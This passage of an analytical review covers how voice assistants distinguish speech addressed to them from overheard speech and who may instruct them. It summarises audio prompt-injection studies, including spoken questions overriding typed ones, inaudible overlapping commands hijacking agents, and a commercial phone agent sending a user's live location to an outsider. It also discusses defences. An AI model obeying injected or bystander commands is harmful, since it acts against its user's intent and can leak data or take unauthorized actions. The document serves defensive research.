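Every scenario in *Duplex-MPE* has two versions, one in which the request names Aria and one in which the listener has to work out from context that the request is for the assistant. In the restaurant scenario, the second version replaces the name with "you've been logging all three numbers", which the speaker would be unlikely to say to a classmate.

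To check that the change mattered, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts showing who said what. It chose to respond to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that did not.

For the eight speech models, the difference was never more than 1.2 points in either direction, and none was statistically significant. MiniCPM-o spoke after both versions of 1,812 requests, only the named version of 98, and only the unnamed version of 74. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 98 to 74 would occur about 8% of the time. The name may have had a small effect on MiniCPM-o, but the counts rule out an effect near 64 points.

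The researchers consider two explanations possible. The speech models may have inferred from context that a request was for them, without needing the name. Or they may not have recognised the name as a cue, and were about equally likely to speak with or without it.

The second reading fits PersonaPlex and the other models that talked through most of the conversation. MiniCPM-o is harder to explain, because it spoke after 94% of the unnamed requests and usually stayed silent when people spoke to each other. Human reviewers judged that all 50 unnamed requests in a sample were for Aria, so the context contained enough information to identify the addressee. But it would be surprising if MiniCPM-o had inferred the addressee from the audio far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did from a perfect transcript. Gemini's low figure may partly reflect caution, because its instructions were to respond only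 when somebody spoke directly to "you, Aria".

A third possible explanation is the timing of the recordings. After a request to Aria, the recording stays silent for up to five seconds to give the model time to start. After an ordinary turn meant for someone else, the next person speaks half a second later. A model that waited for a second of silence before speaking would therefore answer most requests and rarely interrupt, even without detecting whom people were addressing. It would also behave the same whether or not the speaker named Aria, because the pause is the same in both versions.

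This can't be the full explanation, since all the models sometimes spoke when they should have been silent, but it could account for much of MiniCPM-o's apparent skill. A fairer test would leave equally long pauses after remarks to other people, as often happens in real conversations.

### Overheard speech that the assistant needs

The two newest benchmarks treat overheard content in nearly opposite ways. In Dong and colleagues' Ignore test, a reply fails if the remark to Nadia affects it at all. In *Duplex-MPE*, the assistant often has to use what people said to each other. In the restaurant scenario, for example, classmates mention the prices to each other, and a model that discarded those remarks could not identify the cheapest place.

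Both standards are reasonable for their own recordings, because the remark about the water bottle has nothing to do with the sofa, while the question is about the prices. But neither benchmark mixes relevant and irrelevant remarks in a way that would test whether a model can tell them apart. A model could do well on one by keeping everything, or on the other by forgetting everything not addressed to it.

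Sometimes overheard speech should also change what the assistant is doing. In most of the *Duplex-MPE* conversations, somebody asks Aria a question and then a person answers it or says that no answer is needed. If Aria is still talking then, it should stop. MiniCPM-o stopped within two seconds and stayed silent in 56% of the cases that counted. Voila did so in 91% and FLM-Audio in less than 1%.

None of these tests directly measures whether an assistant can use other people's talk as information without treating it as a request, because they score a reply that mentions the water bottle in passing as the same failure as one that tries to fetch it.

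### Synthetic voices and automatic judges

Nearly all the overheard speech in these results is synthetic. Listeners rated the synthetic voices used by Dong and colleagues an average of 3.43 out of 5 for naturalness, and about a quarter of the ratings were below "acceptable". Real people hesitate, mumble and trail off, and a remark to a friend often has a different tone from a request to a machine. A model might do worse on real speech because it is messier, or better because synthetic voices lack some of the cues that a speaker has turned to someone else.

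The artificial acoustics may also make the task easier. Lin and colleagues made all speech meant for others quieter and more muffled than speech meant for the assistant, and Dong and colleagues copied their method. A model could therefore score well by ignoring quiet, muffled speech, whoever it was for. Such a model would also ignore a user calling out a request from across the kitchen. Neither benchmark includes quiet requests to the assistant or loud remarks to someone standing beside it.

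The wording of the side remarks in the Ignore test also makes them easier to recognize. The prompts for these remarks required each one to be clearly addressed to another person, for instance by name, and to be unrelated to the request. Everyday remarks are rarely this clear. For example, "Turn it up a bit", said to a friend at the stove, could just as well be about the music.

*Duplex-MPE* avoids the problem of muffled speech, but its speakers take turns and never overlap, so the models don't have to separate simultaneous voices.

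Two other benchmarks from 2026 use recordings of people. According to *Duplex-MPE*, WearVox contains 3,842 recordings made with several microphones on AI glasses while bystanders were present, and one of its five tasks is to reject side talk. The recordings should preserve the cues that synthetic recordings lose, such as a voice's direction. But WearVox does not test models in a live exchange, so it can't measure whether they interrupt or stop talking at the wrong moment.

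HumDial tests live exchanges using two-channel recordings of human conversations, although Dong and colleagues count none of its 5,000 cases as real-world interaction, perhaps because the people in them were acting out prepared situations. In one set of tests, the model must reject speech from a third party or speech directed at someone else. The assistant serves one designated user and must filter out speech from anybody else, so HumDial does not test whether the model can help several people in the same conversation.

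Language models also do most of the scoring. For *Duplex-MPE*, people checked samples of Claude Opus 5's verdicts. They agreed with 99 of 100 on whether an answer was correct, and with 98 of 100 on whether a remark was an intrusion or a harmless acknowledgement. This agreement is reassuring, although the samples came from only five of the eight models.

The Ignore scores have less support. GPT-5.4 both wrote the scripts and judged the replies. Human reviewers confirmed that the models should ignore the overheard speech in all 40 recordings they checked, but they did not check GPT-5.4's verdicts on the replies. Those verdicts are harder to make, because the judge has to decide from a transcript whether a remark influenced a reply. A simple control would be to play the same request without the remark and see whether the reply changed.

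### Situations that nobody tested

None of the three benchmarks with results includes a television that is louder than the user or plays all evening. Their background speech is a single faint remark, whereas a television drama may contain hundreds of lines, some of them questions. In Kim and colleagues' tests, television more than tripled their detector's false acceptance rate, so it may well cause more errors in conversational models too.

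The closed models in the Ignore test date from September 2026 and do not include GPT‑Live, which may handle a side remark differently from GPT-Realtime-2.1.

The scores also cover only what the models said, but an assistant with tools can act without speaking. If the user told a friend to order more coffee and the assistant silently placed the order, it would pass the test for staying silent. It would also pass the test of its later reply if it then answered the original question without mentioning coffee. A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests how speech models use tools, but according to the comparison by Dong and colleagues, it has no cases in which the model must ignore speech meant for someone else.

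## Instruction and content: whose words count

The sentence "cancel Friday's booking" can be an instruction for an assistant to carry out, or content for it to transcribe, summarise, translate or ignore. The words are the same either way, so the assistant has to work out which it is from who is speaking and what the user has asked it to do.

Whether a talker is addressing the assistant is a separate question from whether the talker has the authority to instruct it. A visitor who says "Alexa, unlock the front door" is clearly addressing the assistant, but the owner may not have given the visitor permission to use it. If a user uploads a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary, the assistant should report any orders a manager gives to the people in the room, but not carry them out. The same applies to orders that someone in the meeting addresses to the assistant by name.

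| Who says "cancel Friday's booking" | Addressed to the assistant | Entitled to instruct it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, to the assistant | Yes | Yes | Cancel the booking |
| A visitor, to the assistant | Yes | No | Decline, or ask the user |
| The user, to a colleague | No | Yes | Nothing |
| A manager, in a recording the user wants summarised | No | No | Mention it in the summary |
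| The same manager, after the user says "do what she asks for in this recording" | No | Yes, through the user | Cancel the booking |

A user can pass authority to somebody else, as the manager's case shows. Authority can also be partial, as when a parent lets a child choose the music but not buy anything. Even if an assistant recognised every voice in the house perfectly, somebody would still have to tell it what each person may ask for.

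### OpenAI's rules for embedded instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, in that order, and then guidelines that a model can set aside if the context calls for it. Tool outputs, quoted text and "multimodal data", which includes audio, have no authority by default. A model must treat any instructions in them as information unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them. This rule predates the 2025 document, since *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version, quotes nearly the same wording.

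This rule handles the recorded meeting correctly but fits live conversation less well. Apart from the Spec's own rules, a model should look for instructions only in the "unquoted plain text" of messages. In what OpenAI called Standard voice mode, software transcribed the user's speech into plain text, which carried the user's authority. Any words transcribed from the television would have carried the same authority. In Advanced voice mode, the model received the audio itself, so a literal reading of the rule would give even the user's own requests no authority. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend that, since the Spec includes examples of the assistant answering spoken requests. But its guidance on voice doesn't cover orders from bystanders.

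In the nearest example, the assistant is explaining the colour of the sky when the user says goodbye to somebody called Terry, who never asks the assistant for anything. The user then apologises and asks the assistant to continue, and it should pick up where it left off.

Other parts of the Spec could extend to bystanders. If a user pastes in somebody else's text without marking it as a quotation, the model should try to infer where that text starts and ends, and treat it as quoted. An assistant could do the same with bystanders' speech. When a tool's output contains instructions, OpenAI tells its models to ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. By that standard, an assistant could turn down the music at a guest's request but would check with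 the owner before unlocking the door.

All this wording is from the October 2025 version. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. The new version updates the ranking of instructions and adds guidance on using context to work out what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The German site KIberblick points out that OpenAI still acknowledges that its models in use do not fully follow the Spec.

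### One channel for everybody

To follow only the user's instructions, a model must identify which words are the user's. In a text conversation, the application labels each message by its source, such as "user" or "tool", and the model cannot change the labels. An application that sends a microphone's signal to a model can label the recording as a whole, but not the separate voices within it. Speech from the user, a visitor and a television is therefore all labeled "user", a weakness that hidden attacks such as AudioHijack also exploit.

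Even a model used only for transcription can mistake content for instructions. Willison (2025), in *New audio models from OpenAI*, worried that transcription software built on a language model might follow instructions in the audio. If somebody in a meeting says "leave this part out of the minutes", an accurate transcript includes that sentence and whatever follows it. A model that treated the sentence as an instruction would omit the passage, and the transcript would not show that anything was missing.

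Willison had no example of this happening in a transcript, but he saw related mistakes when OpenAI's new text-to-speech model read a script aloud. When he added a stage direction in brackets telling the model to whisper the next part, it sometimes whispered and sometimes read out the word "whisper". An OpenAI employee replied that the model could still make such mistakes when reading aloud, but that they should be quite rare.

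Models also don't seem to treat speech as less authoritative than text. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) put misleading suggestions before questions, either typed or spoken by a synthetic voice, and measured how readily models gave in to them. On school mathematics problems with a strongly worded suggestion, speaking the suggestion instead of typing it raised Qwen2-Audio's susceptibility score from 40.5 to 79.6 and GPT-4o-Mini's from 2.2 to 14.4. The suggestions were part of the user's prompt, so the study did not test whether models obey bystanders.

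### Typed questions and spoken ones

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested whether five models could keep to a user's typed question about a recording after an outsider had added sound to it. They used four kinds of added sound:

- a noise that suggested a wrong answer, such as a flushing toilet behind a conversation in an office
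- a spoken question that differed from the typed one
- a spoken stereotype about men or women, where the user had asked about the talker's abilities
- a false spoken claim about how to score the recording, where the user had asked for a rating.

The second kind is the clearest test of whether a model can tell instructions from content. The models should have answered the typed question and treated the spoken one as part of the recording. The table shows how often they resisted the spoken question, with and without a defensive prompt that told them to keep to the user's main request.

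| Model | Resisted, no defensive prompt | Resisted, with defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 32% |
| Salmonn | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92% | 98% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94% | 96% |

The best and worst models differ by 91 percentage points. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on only 84% to 88% of the samples they checked, so differences of a few points mean little. Judging errors could not produce a 91-point gap, though. Replacing synthetic speech with recordings of real speech changed the results by at most 2 points.

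GPT-4o Audio's 3% is striking because OpenAI's rules give audio no authority by default. The reason may be that OpenAI built the model for conversation, where speech in the user's message is usually the user talking, so answering it is normally correct. The same model was the most robust of the five against spoken stereotypes, scoring 0.99 out of 1, but none of the five did well against everything.

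#### Does following instructions well make a model easier to hijack?

Hou and colleagues report that models that scored higher on following written instructions tended to be less resistant to added audio, and that this trend was steepest for spoken questions. This is plausible because a model trained to act on anything that resembles a request may do so no matter who makes it.

But five models are too few to establish much. With five points, a linear correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88, positive or negative, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also compared three abilities with five sets of robustness scores, which gave fifteen chances for a trend to appear by coincidence.

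The three openly available models don't fit the trend. Salmonn scored 17 on the instruction-following test and resisted the spoken question 48% of the time, Qwen2-Audio scored 26 and resisted 10% of the time, and Phi-4-Multimodal scored 45 and resisted 94% of the time. The best instruction-follower of the three was therefore also the most robust. The downward trend appears only when the two proprietary models are included, and those differ from the others in many ways besides instruction-following.

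Hou and colleagues tested the idea by changing the ability within each model. They gave the three open models further training in following instructions, and 13 of the 15 robustness scores fell. This is better evidence for the idea than the correlation, although most of the effect on spoken questions comes from one model. Salmonn's resistance to the spoken question dropped from 48% to 27%, while Phi-4-Multimodal's dropped only from 94% to 90% and Qwen2-Audio's from 10% to 7%. Oddly, three of Qwen2-Audio's five scores are identical after this training and after separate training in reasoning.

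The researchers also report that safer models were more robust. Further safety training changed resistance to the spoken question by at most 1 point, but the three models had already scored 94.5 or higher on the safety test, so they had little room to improve.

### Speech that overlaps the user's

A model could have passed the spoken-question test by obeying text and treating speech as content. A voice agent can't use that rule because its user's instructions are also spoken.

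*Piggybacking on Perception*, from July 2026, tests this harder case with a benchmark called AudioAgentSecurity, in which a third party's speech overlaps the user's spoken request. Some of this speech is inaudible to people, some resembles noise, and some is audible but hard to understand. The researchers ran 11 agents in a closed test environment with simulated tools for tasks ranging from smart-home control to managing money. Another language model then judged from each agent's responses and tool calls whether the agent had followed the third party's instructions.

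On average, the agents followed the outsider in 49.4% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable at 69.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least at 27%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of sounds in the benchmark, because agents followed the outsider 82% of the time with one kind of sound and 6% with another. The agents were also using simulated tools, and a finished product might have blocked some of the actions they attempted.

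Flash-Lite's low figure reflects limited ability rather than good judgement. With no attack, it completed only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, and a model that often fails to carry out users' requests will often fail to carry out an attacker's too. Across the 11 agents, the correlation between completing ordinary requests and following the outsider is about 0.79. A capable model doesn't have to be among the most vulnerable, though. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, the highest share of any agent, but followed the outsider in only 45% of trials, which is below average.

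Attacks also disrupted the user's own task. During attacks, Gemini 3 Pro completed 41% of users' requests and 69.1% of outsiders' requests, so it must have carried out both in at least a tenth of trials. A user who gets what they asked for has little reason to suspect an attack.

Two models appear in both studies, and they rank in opposite order. In Hou and colleagues' test, Qwen-Omni-Turbo resisted spoken questions 92% of the time and GPT-4o Audio only 3%. In AudioAgentSecurity, Qwen-Omni-Turbo followed the outsider slightly more often than GPT-4o Audio did, 56% of the time against 50%. A model's resistance evidently depends a great deal on how the user's own request arrives, so a good score with typed requests doesn't guarantee a good score with spoken ones.

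The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. Twenty volunteers made the same harmless request, about the weather and a travel route, without knowing when an attack would come. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. They noticed some of the other sounds more often but did not always understand them. In one demonstration, the phone sent its user's live location to an outsider. All the volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, and the trials used one phone model, so the rates may not hold for other people and devices. The researchers reported the problem to the Doubao and Qwen teams before publication.

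### Telling the model what to ignore

The simplest remedy is a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, that tells the model to follow the user and ignore competing commands. In Hou and colleagues' test, such prompts raised resistance by 27 percentage points for Salmonn and 22 for Qwen2-Audio. GPT-4o Audio, which had the lowest resistance to begin with, improved only from 3% to 5%, and adding a spoken version of the warning brought it to 12%. AudioAgentSecurity compared defences on only one model, where two prompt-based defences lowered the attack success rate, but by less than a method that analysed the sound.

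A prompt can specify whose instructions a model should follow, but the model must still identify who said what. This may be the harder part when two voices overlap in one recording.

### Checking the voice

The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* tries to detect a second talker before the recording reaches the model. It works in three steps:

1. Software separates the recording into two tracks and checks whether the weaker one is loud enough to matter.
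2. It compares the voices on the two tracks to see whether they belong to the same person.
3. It transcribes the weaker track to check that it contains meaningful words, and not only laughter or an "mm-hm".

The system blocks the request if the second track is loud enough, has a different voice and contains meaningful words. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, which makes it practical for a shared device.

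The system detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the kind of sound. The attackers' average success rate across all kinds fell from 49% to 14%, but for one kind it was still 34%. The system also raised false alarms when the researchers mixed ordinary requests with background noise from real places, using 200 requests for each place. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of requests in a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A household that made 20 requests a day would lose about three of them at the cafeteria's rate and seven at the meeting room's. The researchers did not test a kitchen with the television on, but a television also adds a second voice speaking meaningful words.

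The method also doesn't determine who may give orders. It treats any second voice as an intruder, even that of a partner whose help the user would welcome. And when a visitor gives an order while everyone else is quiet, the method has no other voice to compare with the visitor's.

Speaker verification handles the visitor better. It compares a voice with a stored sample from an authorised person and rejects voices that don't match. But someone has to record that sample first, which is inconvenient for guests and for shared devices. Verification can also mistake an imitation for the real person, as Siri did with some synthetic voices in the DolphinAttack tests. A modern clone of the owner's voice would presumably fool it more often, and a replayed recording can match the sample because it contains the owner's real voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* lists both as weaknesses of its own defence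 too.

Recorded content also doesn't become an instruction just because the voice matches the user's. If the user asks for a summary of a recorded meeting in which they tell a colleague to cancel a booking, the assistant should still only write the summary.

### Confirmation and limits on tools

No check on the sound is reliable enough to authorise every action, so it makes sense to ask the user before some of them. Let q be the probability that a command did not come from somebody entitled to give it, H the harm if the assistant obeys it anyway, and c the cost of bothering the user with a question. Asking is worthwhile when

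q × H > c

Suppose one command in a hundred is unauthorised, and a needless question annoys the user about as much as losing 10 cents. The assistant should then confirm any purchase above $10, because the expected loss from not asking would exceed 10 cents (0.01 × $10). It should set a timer without asking, since an unwanted timer does almost no harm. If better detection cut the unauthorised share to one in a thousand, the purchase threshold would rise to $100.

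This calculation suits accidents better than attacks, since an attacker can choose the most damaging command and repeat it. A fixed rule is safer for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

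A spoken confirmation has the same weakness as a spoken command. If the assistant asks "Shall I place the order?" and somebody on television says "yes", it must again work out who spoke. Confirming on a phone screen avoids the problem but removes much of the convenience of a voice assistant. People who see the same question twenty times a day may well start to approve it without reading, which is another reason to ask for confirmation only when an action matters.

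Developers can also limit what an assistant can do. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes Lockdown Mode, which restricts or switches off risky features such as web browsing. This makes it harder for a successful injection to send the user's data elsewhere. Its main advantage over a system prompt is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising the injection.

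TechRepublic also advises developers to have the application check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions. This would prevent an outsider from reaching somebody else's account, but it would not stop the coffee advert from triggering an order, because the order would come from the user's own account and the user is allowed to buy coffee.

Limits that depend on the task are stricter. An assistant summarising a recording doesn't need tools for email, bookings or payments. If the application withholds those tools until the summary is finished, the manager's order to cancel Friday's booking can at most distort the summary. A kitchen assistant is harder to restrict this way, because a user may want a timer, a song and a grocery order within a few minutes.

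## Is human listening the right standard?

A person helping in the kitchen could also set timers, change the music and order groceries, and nobody would have to restrict what they can do to stop them from obeying an advert. This suggests that a device should listen as people do. The argument for making human scene analysis the standard has four steps:

1. People sharing a room can usually tell which speech is meant for the device.
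2. They do this by grouping sounds into sources, selecting a source to follow, and judging whom the talker is addressing.
3. A device that acts on an unintended instruction has departed from human listening at one of these points.
4. So a device that listened as people do would not act on it.

### How well people judge the addressee

Lunsford and Oviatt (2006), in *Human perception of intended addressee during computer-assisted meetings*, asked 16 people whether speakers in recorded meetings were talking to a computer or to another person. The researchers matched the utterances by purpose, so participants couldn't assume that every request was for the computer. Participants were right 46% of the time from a transcript, 58% from sound, 57% from silent video and 63% from video with sound. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

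It is hard to tell from someone's voice whether they are speaking to a machine or a person when the two conversations are similar. *Using Complexity-Identical Human- and Machine-Directed Utterances to Investigate Addressee Detection* (Akhtiamov, Siegert and colleagues, 2020) used German phone calls in which people booked restaurant tables with a human agent or a simulated computer system. The agent and the system made identical statements, so the main remaining difference was that callers knew which one they were talking to. Averaged over the two kinds of call, native listeners classified 59.6% of utterances correctly, and a trained classifier 62.8%.

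People also find it hard to tell who is being addressed in a meeting. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) had 12 people watch two four-person meetings and say whom each utterance was for. Their answers matched the reference labels 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their score. The trained annotators who labelled these meetings also agreed only moderately with each other.

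Some of that disagreement may have no right answer. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) analyses labels from several annotators and proposes that speech can be addressed to someone to a greater or lesser degree.

The people in these tests were paying attention, but someone focused on one conversation can miss their own name spoken by another voice, or a man repeating that he is a gorilla.

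Human listeners may do better in ordinary life than in these studies, which mostly tested outsiders judging recordings. A person in the kitchen knows the others, remembers what they were talking about, and can ask. Akhtiamov and colleagues point out that people who switch between a human and a machine within one conversation also have a strong reason to change how they speak, which people making the separate phone calls did not have. Listeners can make good use of such changes. In *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages*, adults could tell whether somebody speaking an unfamiliar language was addressing a child or an adult 82.1% of the time.

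Missing a remark is also harmless in one respect, because people can't carry out an order they didn't hear. It may be safer to claim only that people seldom act on speech meant for someone else, although listeners in the call-sign task often carried out the wrong talker's instruction. Listening in an ordinary kitchen is probably easier than that task, but none of these studies measured how often people make this mistake there.

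### More than hearing

Participants in the Lunsford and Oviatt study said the most useful cues were tone of voice, the speaker's gaze and the gaze of the other people. Only tone of voice can be heard. Gaze also misled them, because speakers often looked at the computer while talking to a colleague. Lunsford and Oviatt concluded that people rely on cues that suit conversation between humans even when this makes them less accurate. A device that copied human listeners exactly would make the same mistakes. Lunsford and Oviatt also concluded that a system based on how people actually behave around computers might do better.

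For models, the words and the earlier conversation seem to matter most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in the meetings fell from 61.4% to 38.3% when Fukuda and colleagues removed the preceding conversation. Accuracy was 61.1% without the sound and 59.6% without sound or video. *BEARING* (2026), a study of conversations among several people, also found that a transcript alone came within about a point of every richer input for identifying the addressee. The direction of the sound was more useful for identifying the speaker.

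The models may use sound and gaze badly, so these results don't show that sound and gaze contain little information. Gemini improved slightly, to 64.1%, when it received written labels of where each speaker was looking, even though it already had the video.

A defender of the argument can reasonably count gaze and earlier conversation as part of judging the addressee, but this changes the standard. A listener can use grouping and selection to tell that certain words came from one voice, but also has to understand the situation to work out who they were meant for. Theories of auditory scene analysis don't explain how people do that.

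### Failures outside hearing

Some failures happen before the device can group or select sounds. An ultrasonic command, for example, causes the microphone itself to produce a speech signal that matches no audible sound in the room.

Other failures happen after the device has understood everything correctly. Akhtiamov and colleagues cite a 2016 Forbes report about a neighbour who unlocked someone's front door through Siri without permission. Siri may well have picked out the right voice and correctly taken the words as a request to it. A person indoors might have refused to open the door, but only because they knew the neighbour had no right to come in.

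One could add two more steps to human listening, receiving the sound at the beginning and judging the talker's authority at the end. Every unintended instruction would then depart from human listening at some step, but only because the steps would cover everything that could go wrong. Including judgments of authority would also make knowing who lives in the house part of "listening".

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that comparing a system with people helps to locate a failure but doesn't determine how to fix it. An investigator could ask how a careful person in the same room would have interpreted the sound.

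| What the person makes of the sound | Where to look for the fault | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | The microphone, or the device's use of masked sound | A cover that absorbs ultrasound, or a masking filter |
| Hears static | The recogniser's response to sounds that people don't take for speech | A detector trained on disguised commands |
| Understands the words and thinks they are for someone else | The device's judgement of the addressee | Stored fingerprints of known adverts |
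| Thinks the words are for the device, but knows the talker has no permission | The rules about who may ask for what | Confirmation on the owner's phone |

Most of these remedies are unlike human listening. People don't recognise adverts by checking them against a weekly list of fingerprints, and the ear has no defence against speech comparable to a microphone cover. The weaker claim also holds despite the poor scores in the addressee tests, because an investigator can replay the recording, ask the people involved what they meant, and take as long as necessary.

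### When people are fooled too

A device with human listening could still act on unintended instructions, contrary to the argument's conclusion, because some sounds deceive people too. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged an AI-generated voice and the real person's voice to be the same speaker about 80% of the time, so a device that was no better than these listeners would often accept a clone of its owner. The listeners correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to such voices but did not make the listeners any better at identifying them.

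People may be better at recognizing clones of voices they know well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used unfamiliar voices, but suggests that a clone might be less convincing to the speaker's partner or friends. This is plausible, but even a perfect memory for voices would not help a listener detect a recording of the real person. The listener might still become suspicious because the person was not in the room or the request made no sense, but that again depends on more than hearing.

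A device with the same stages as human listening would not necessarily produce the same results either. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) found that an attacker with full knowledge of some learned noise-removal systems could make them output entirely different words. Systems with random steps in their processing were more resistant.

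Strictly, this doesn't refute the argument, because software that turns one sentence into another doesn't match human listening. But it means that engineers can't meet the human standard just by adding a stage that cleans or separates the sound. They also have to check that the output words are the ones a person would have heard.

A device that met the standard would ignore commands that people can't hear or can't recognise as speech, which would be a considerable gain. It would still be vulnerable to cloned voices, recordings and anything else that fools people.

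### The cost of ignoring the background

People in a kitchen also respond to sounds that aren't directed at them. They investigate when a smoke alarm sounds in the next room, and they remember a guest's remark about a nut allergy when they choose a recipe. An assistant that ignored everything except speech addressed to it would be harder to hijack, but it would miss both the alarm and the allergy.

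*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, September 2026) tested a related ability, speaking up without being asked. The researchers wrote 40 monologues about everyday topics and played them in synthetic voices to models from five families. Only one sentence varied within each topic. For example, it could be neutral, ask the model a question, make a false claim or mention something dangerous that the speaker was about to do.

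The speaker then kept talking, with the gaps between words shortened so that pauses would not prompt a reply. In one condition, the researchers instead inserted 1.5 seconds of silence after a neutral sentence. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the basic version of each model started to speak within four seconds.

| Model | Neutral sentence | Question to the model | False fact | Danger | Neutral sentence, then silence |
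|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| PersonaPlex | 10 | 34 | 7 | 16 | 83 |
| VoiceChat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 68 |

False facts and dangers made little difference to any of the models. The speaker also told Moshi and PersonaPlex at the start to interrupt if anything was wrong or unsafe, but this hardly changed the results.

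MiniCPM-o 4.5 almost never spoke while the speaker was talking, but when the speaker paused, it spoke 98% of the time, even though nobody had asked it anything. This fits the suspicion that its good results in *Duplex-MPE* came partly from the longer pauses after requests.

In a separate test, Peng and colleagues left ten seconds of silence after the key sentence, so Moshi and PersonaPlex had plenty of time to reply. Moshi challenged the false claim in 14% of its non-empty replies and PersonaPlex in 15%. They warned of the danger in only 4% and 7%. When the sentence was a direct question, 74% and 82% of their replies were relevant. So the main problem can't be that they lacked a chance to speak.

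The researchers leave open whether the models failed to notice the problem or noticed it and said nothing. For false facts, they checked whether Moshi and PersonaPlex became more likely to speak even when they stayed silent, by measuring the probability each model assigned to producing a word at each moment. A question raised this probability, but a false fact slightly lowered it. This suggests the models were not close to objecting, though a model could represent the error internally without becoming more likely to speak.

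The study did not test people on the same monologues. People often let a false claim pass because correcting someone is awkward, so a perfect score would not be a realistic human standard, though silence about an imminent danger is harder to excuse. The study also left out the leading commercial models. In its tests, the user described the danger aloud, and there were no alarms or remarks between other people. It would be surprising if the tested models did better with a warning from across the room.

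Dong and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the "Ignore" test, also tests a similar ability with "Interrupt". The model must cut in at least a second before the user finishes and provide the specific help or constraint the situation requires. Just announcing an interruption doesn't count. A model therefore can't do well on both tests by always staying silent or by reacting to everything.

Some assistants are meant to work entirely from overheard speech. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys designs for systems that listen to people talking to each other and help in the background, for example by finding a weather forecast while a family plans a hike. Such a system has to infer what people want without being able to ask them. It can also annoy them with too many suggestions, and constant monitoring raises serious privacy concerns.

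One compromise is to keep a short, continually overwritten recording and process it only when the user asks for help. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite an experiment in which having users request help led to one-fifth as many activations as constant monitoring. A short recording could be enough to explain why the kitchen has just gone dark. But it would not help a user who hasn't noticed a pan on fire, because that user has no reason to ask.

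### Information without obedience

An assistant can learn from a remark without obeying it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow those instructions directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to help.

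OpenAI's 2025 rules include a similar example. A user pastes in an article and asks for an email summarising it, but the article ends with an instruction to search the user's messages for private data and forward them. The assistant should draft the summary, point out the suspicious instruction, and ask whether the user wants it carried out. It treats the instruction as information about the article, and perhaps about an attack.

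Both examples involve text, but the principle also makes sense for overheard speech. Anthropic adds that Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people in a conversation even when it doesn't have to follow their instructions. An assistant that did this could warn a visitor about a hot pan even if the visitor had no authority to give it instructions.

One way to tell whether an assistant is using speech as information or obeying it is to ask whether it would do the same if it had learned the fact another way. Suppose one person in the kitchen tells another, "Turn off the oven, something's burning." The assistant learns that something may be burning. It could have learned the same from a smoke sensor, and in either case it should alert the user. If it turns off the oven merely because it heard the order, it has obeyed somebody who wasn't talking to it. When an advert says "order more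 coffee", the assistant learns only that an advert is playing, which gives it no reason to buy anything.

Zhu and Callison-Burch draw a different distinction, between read-only help, such as looking something up, and read-write help, which changes something. An assistant that looks up a product because an advert told it to has obeyed the advert, even though the search changes nothing. An assistant that adds an appointment to the calendar after overhearing a date may be doing what its user wants, if the user has asked it to record such plans.

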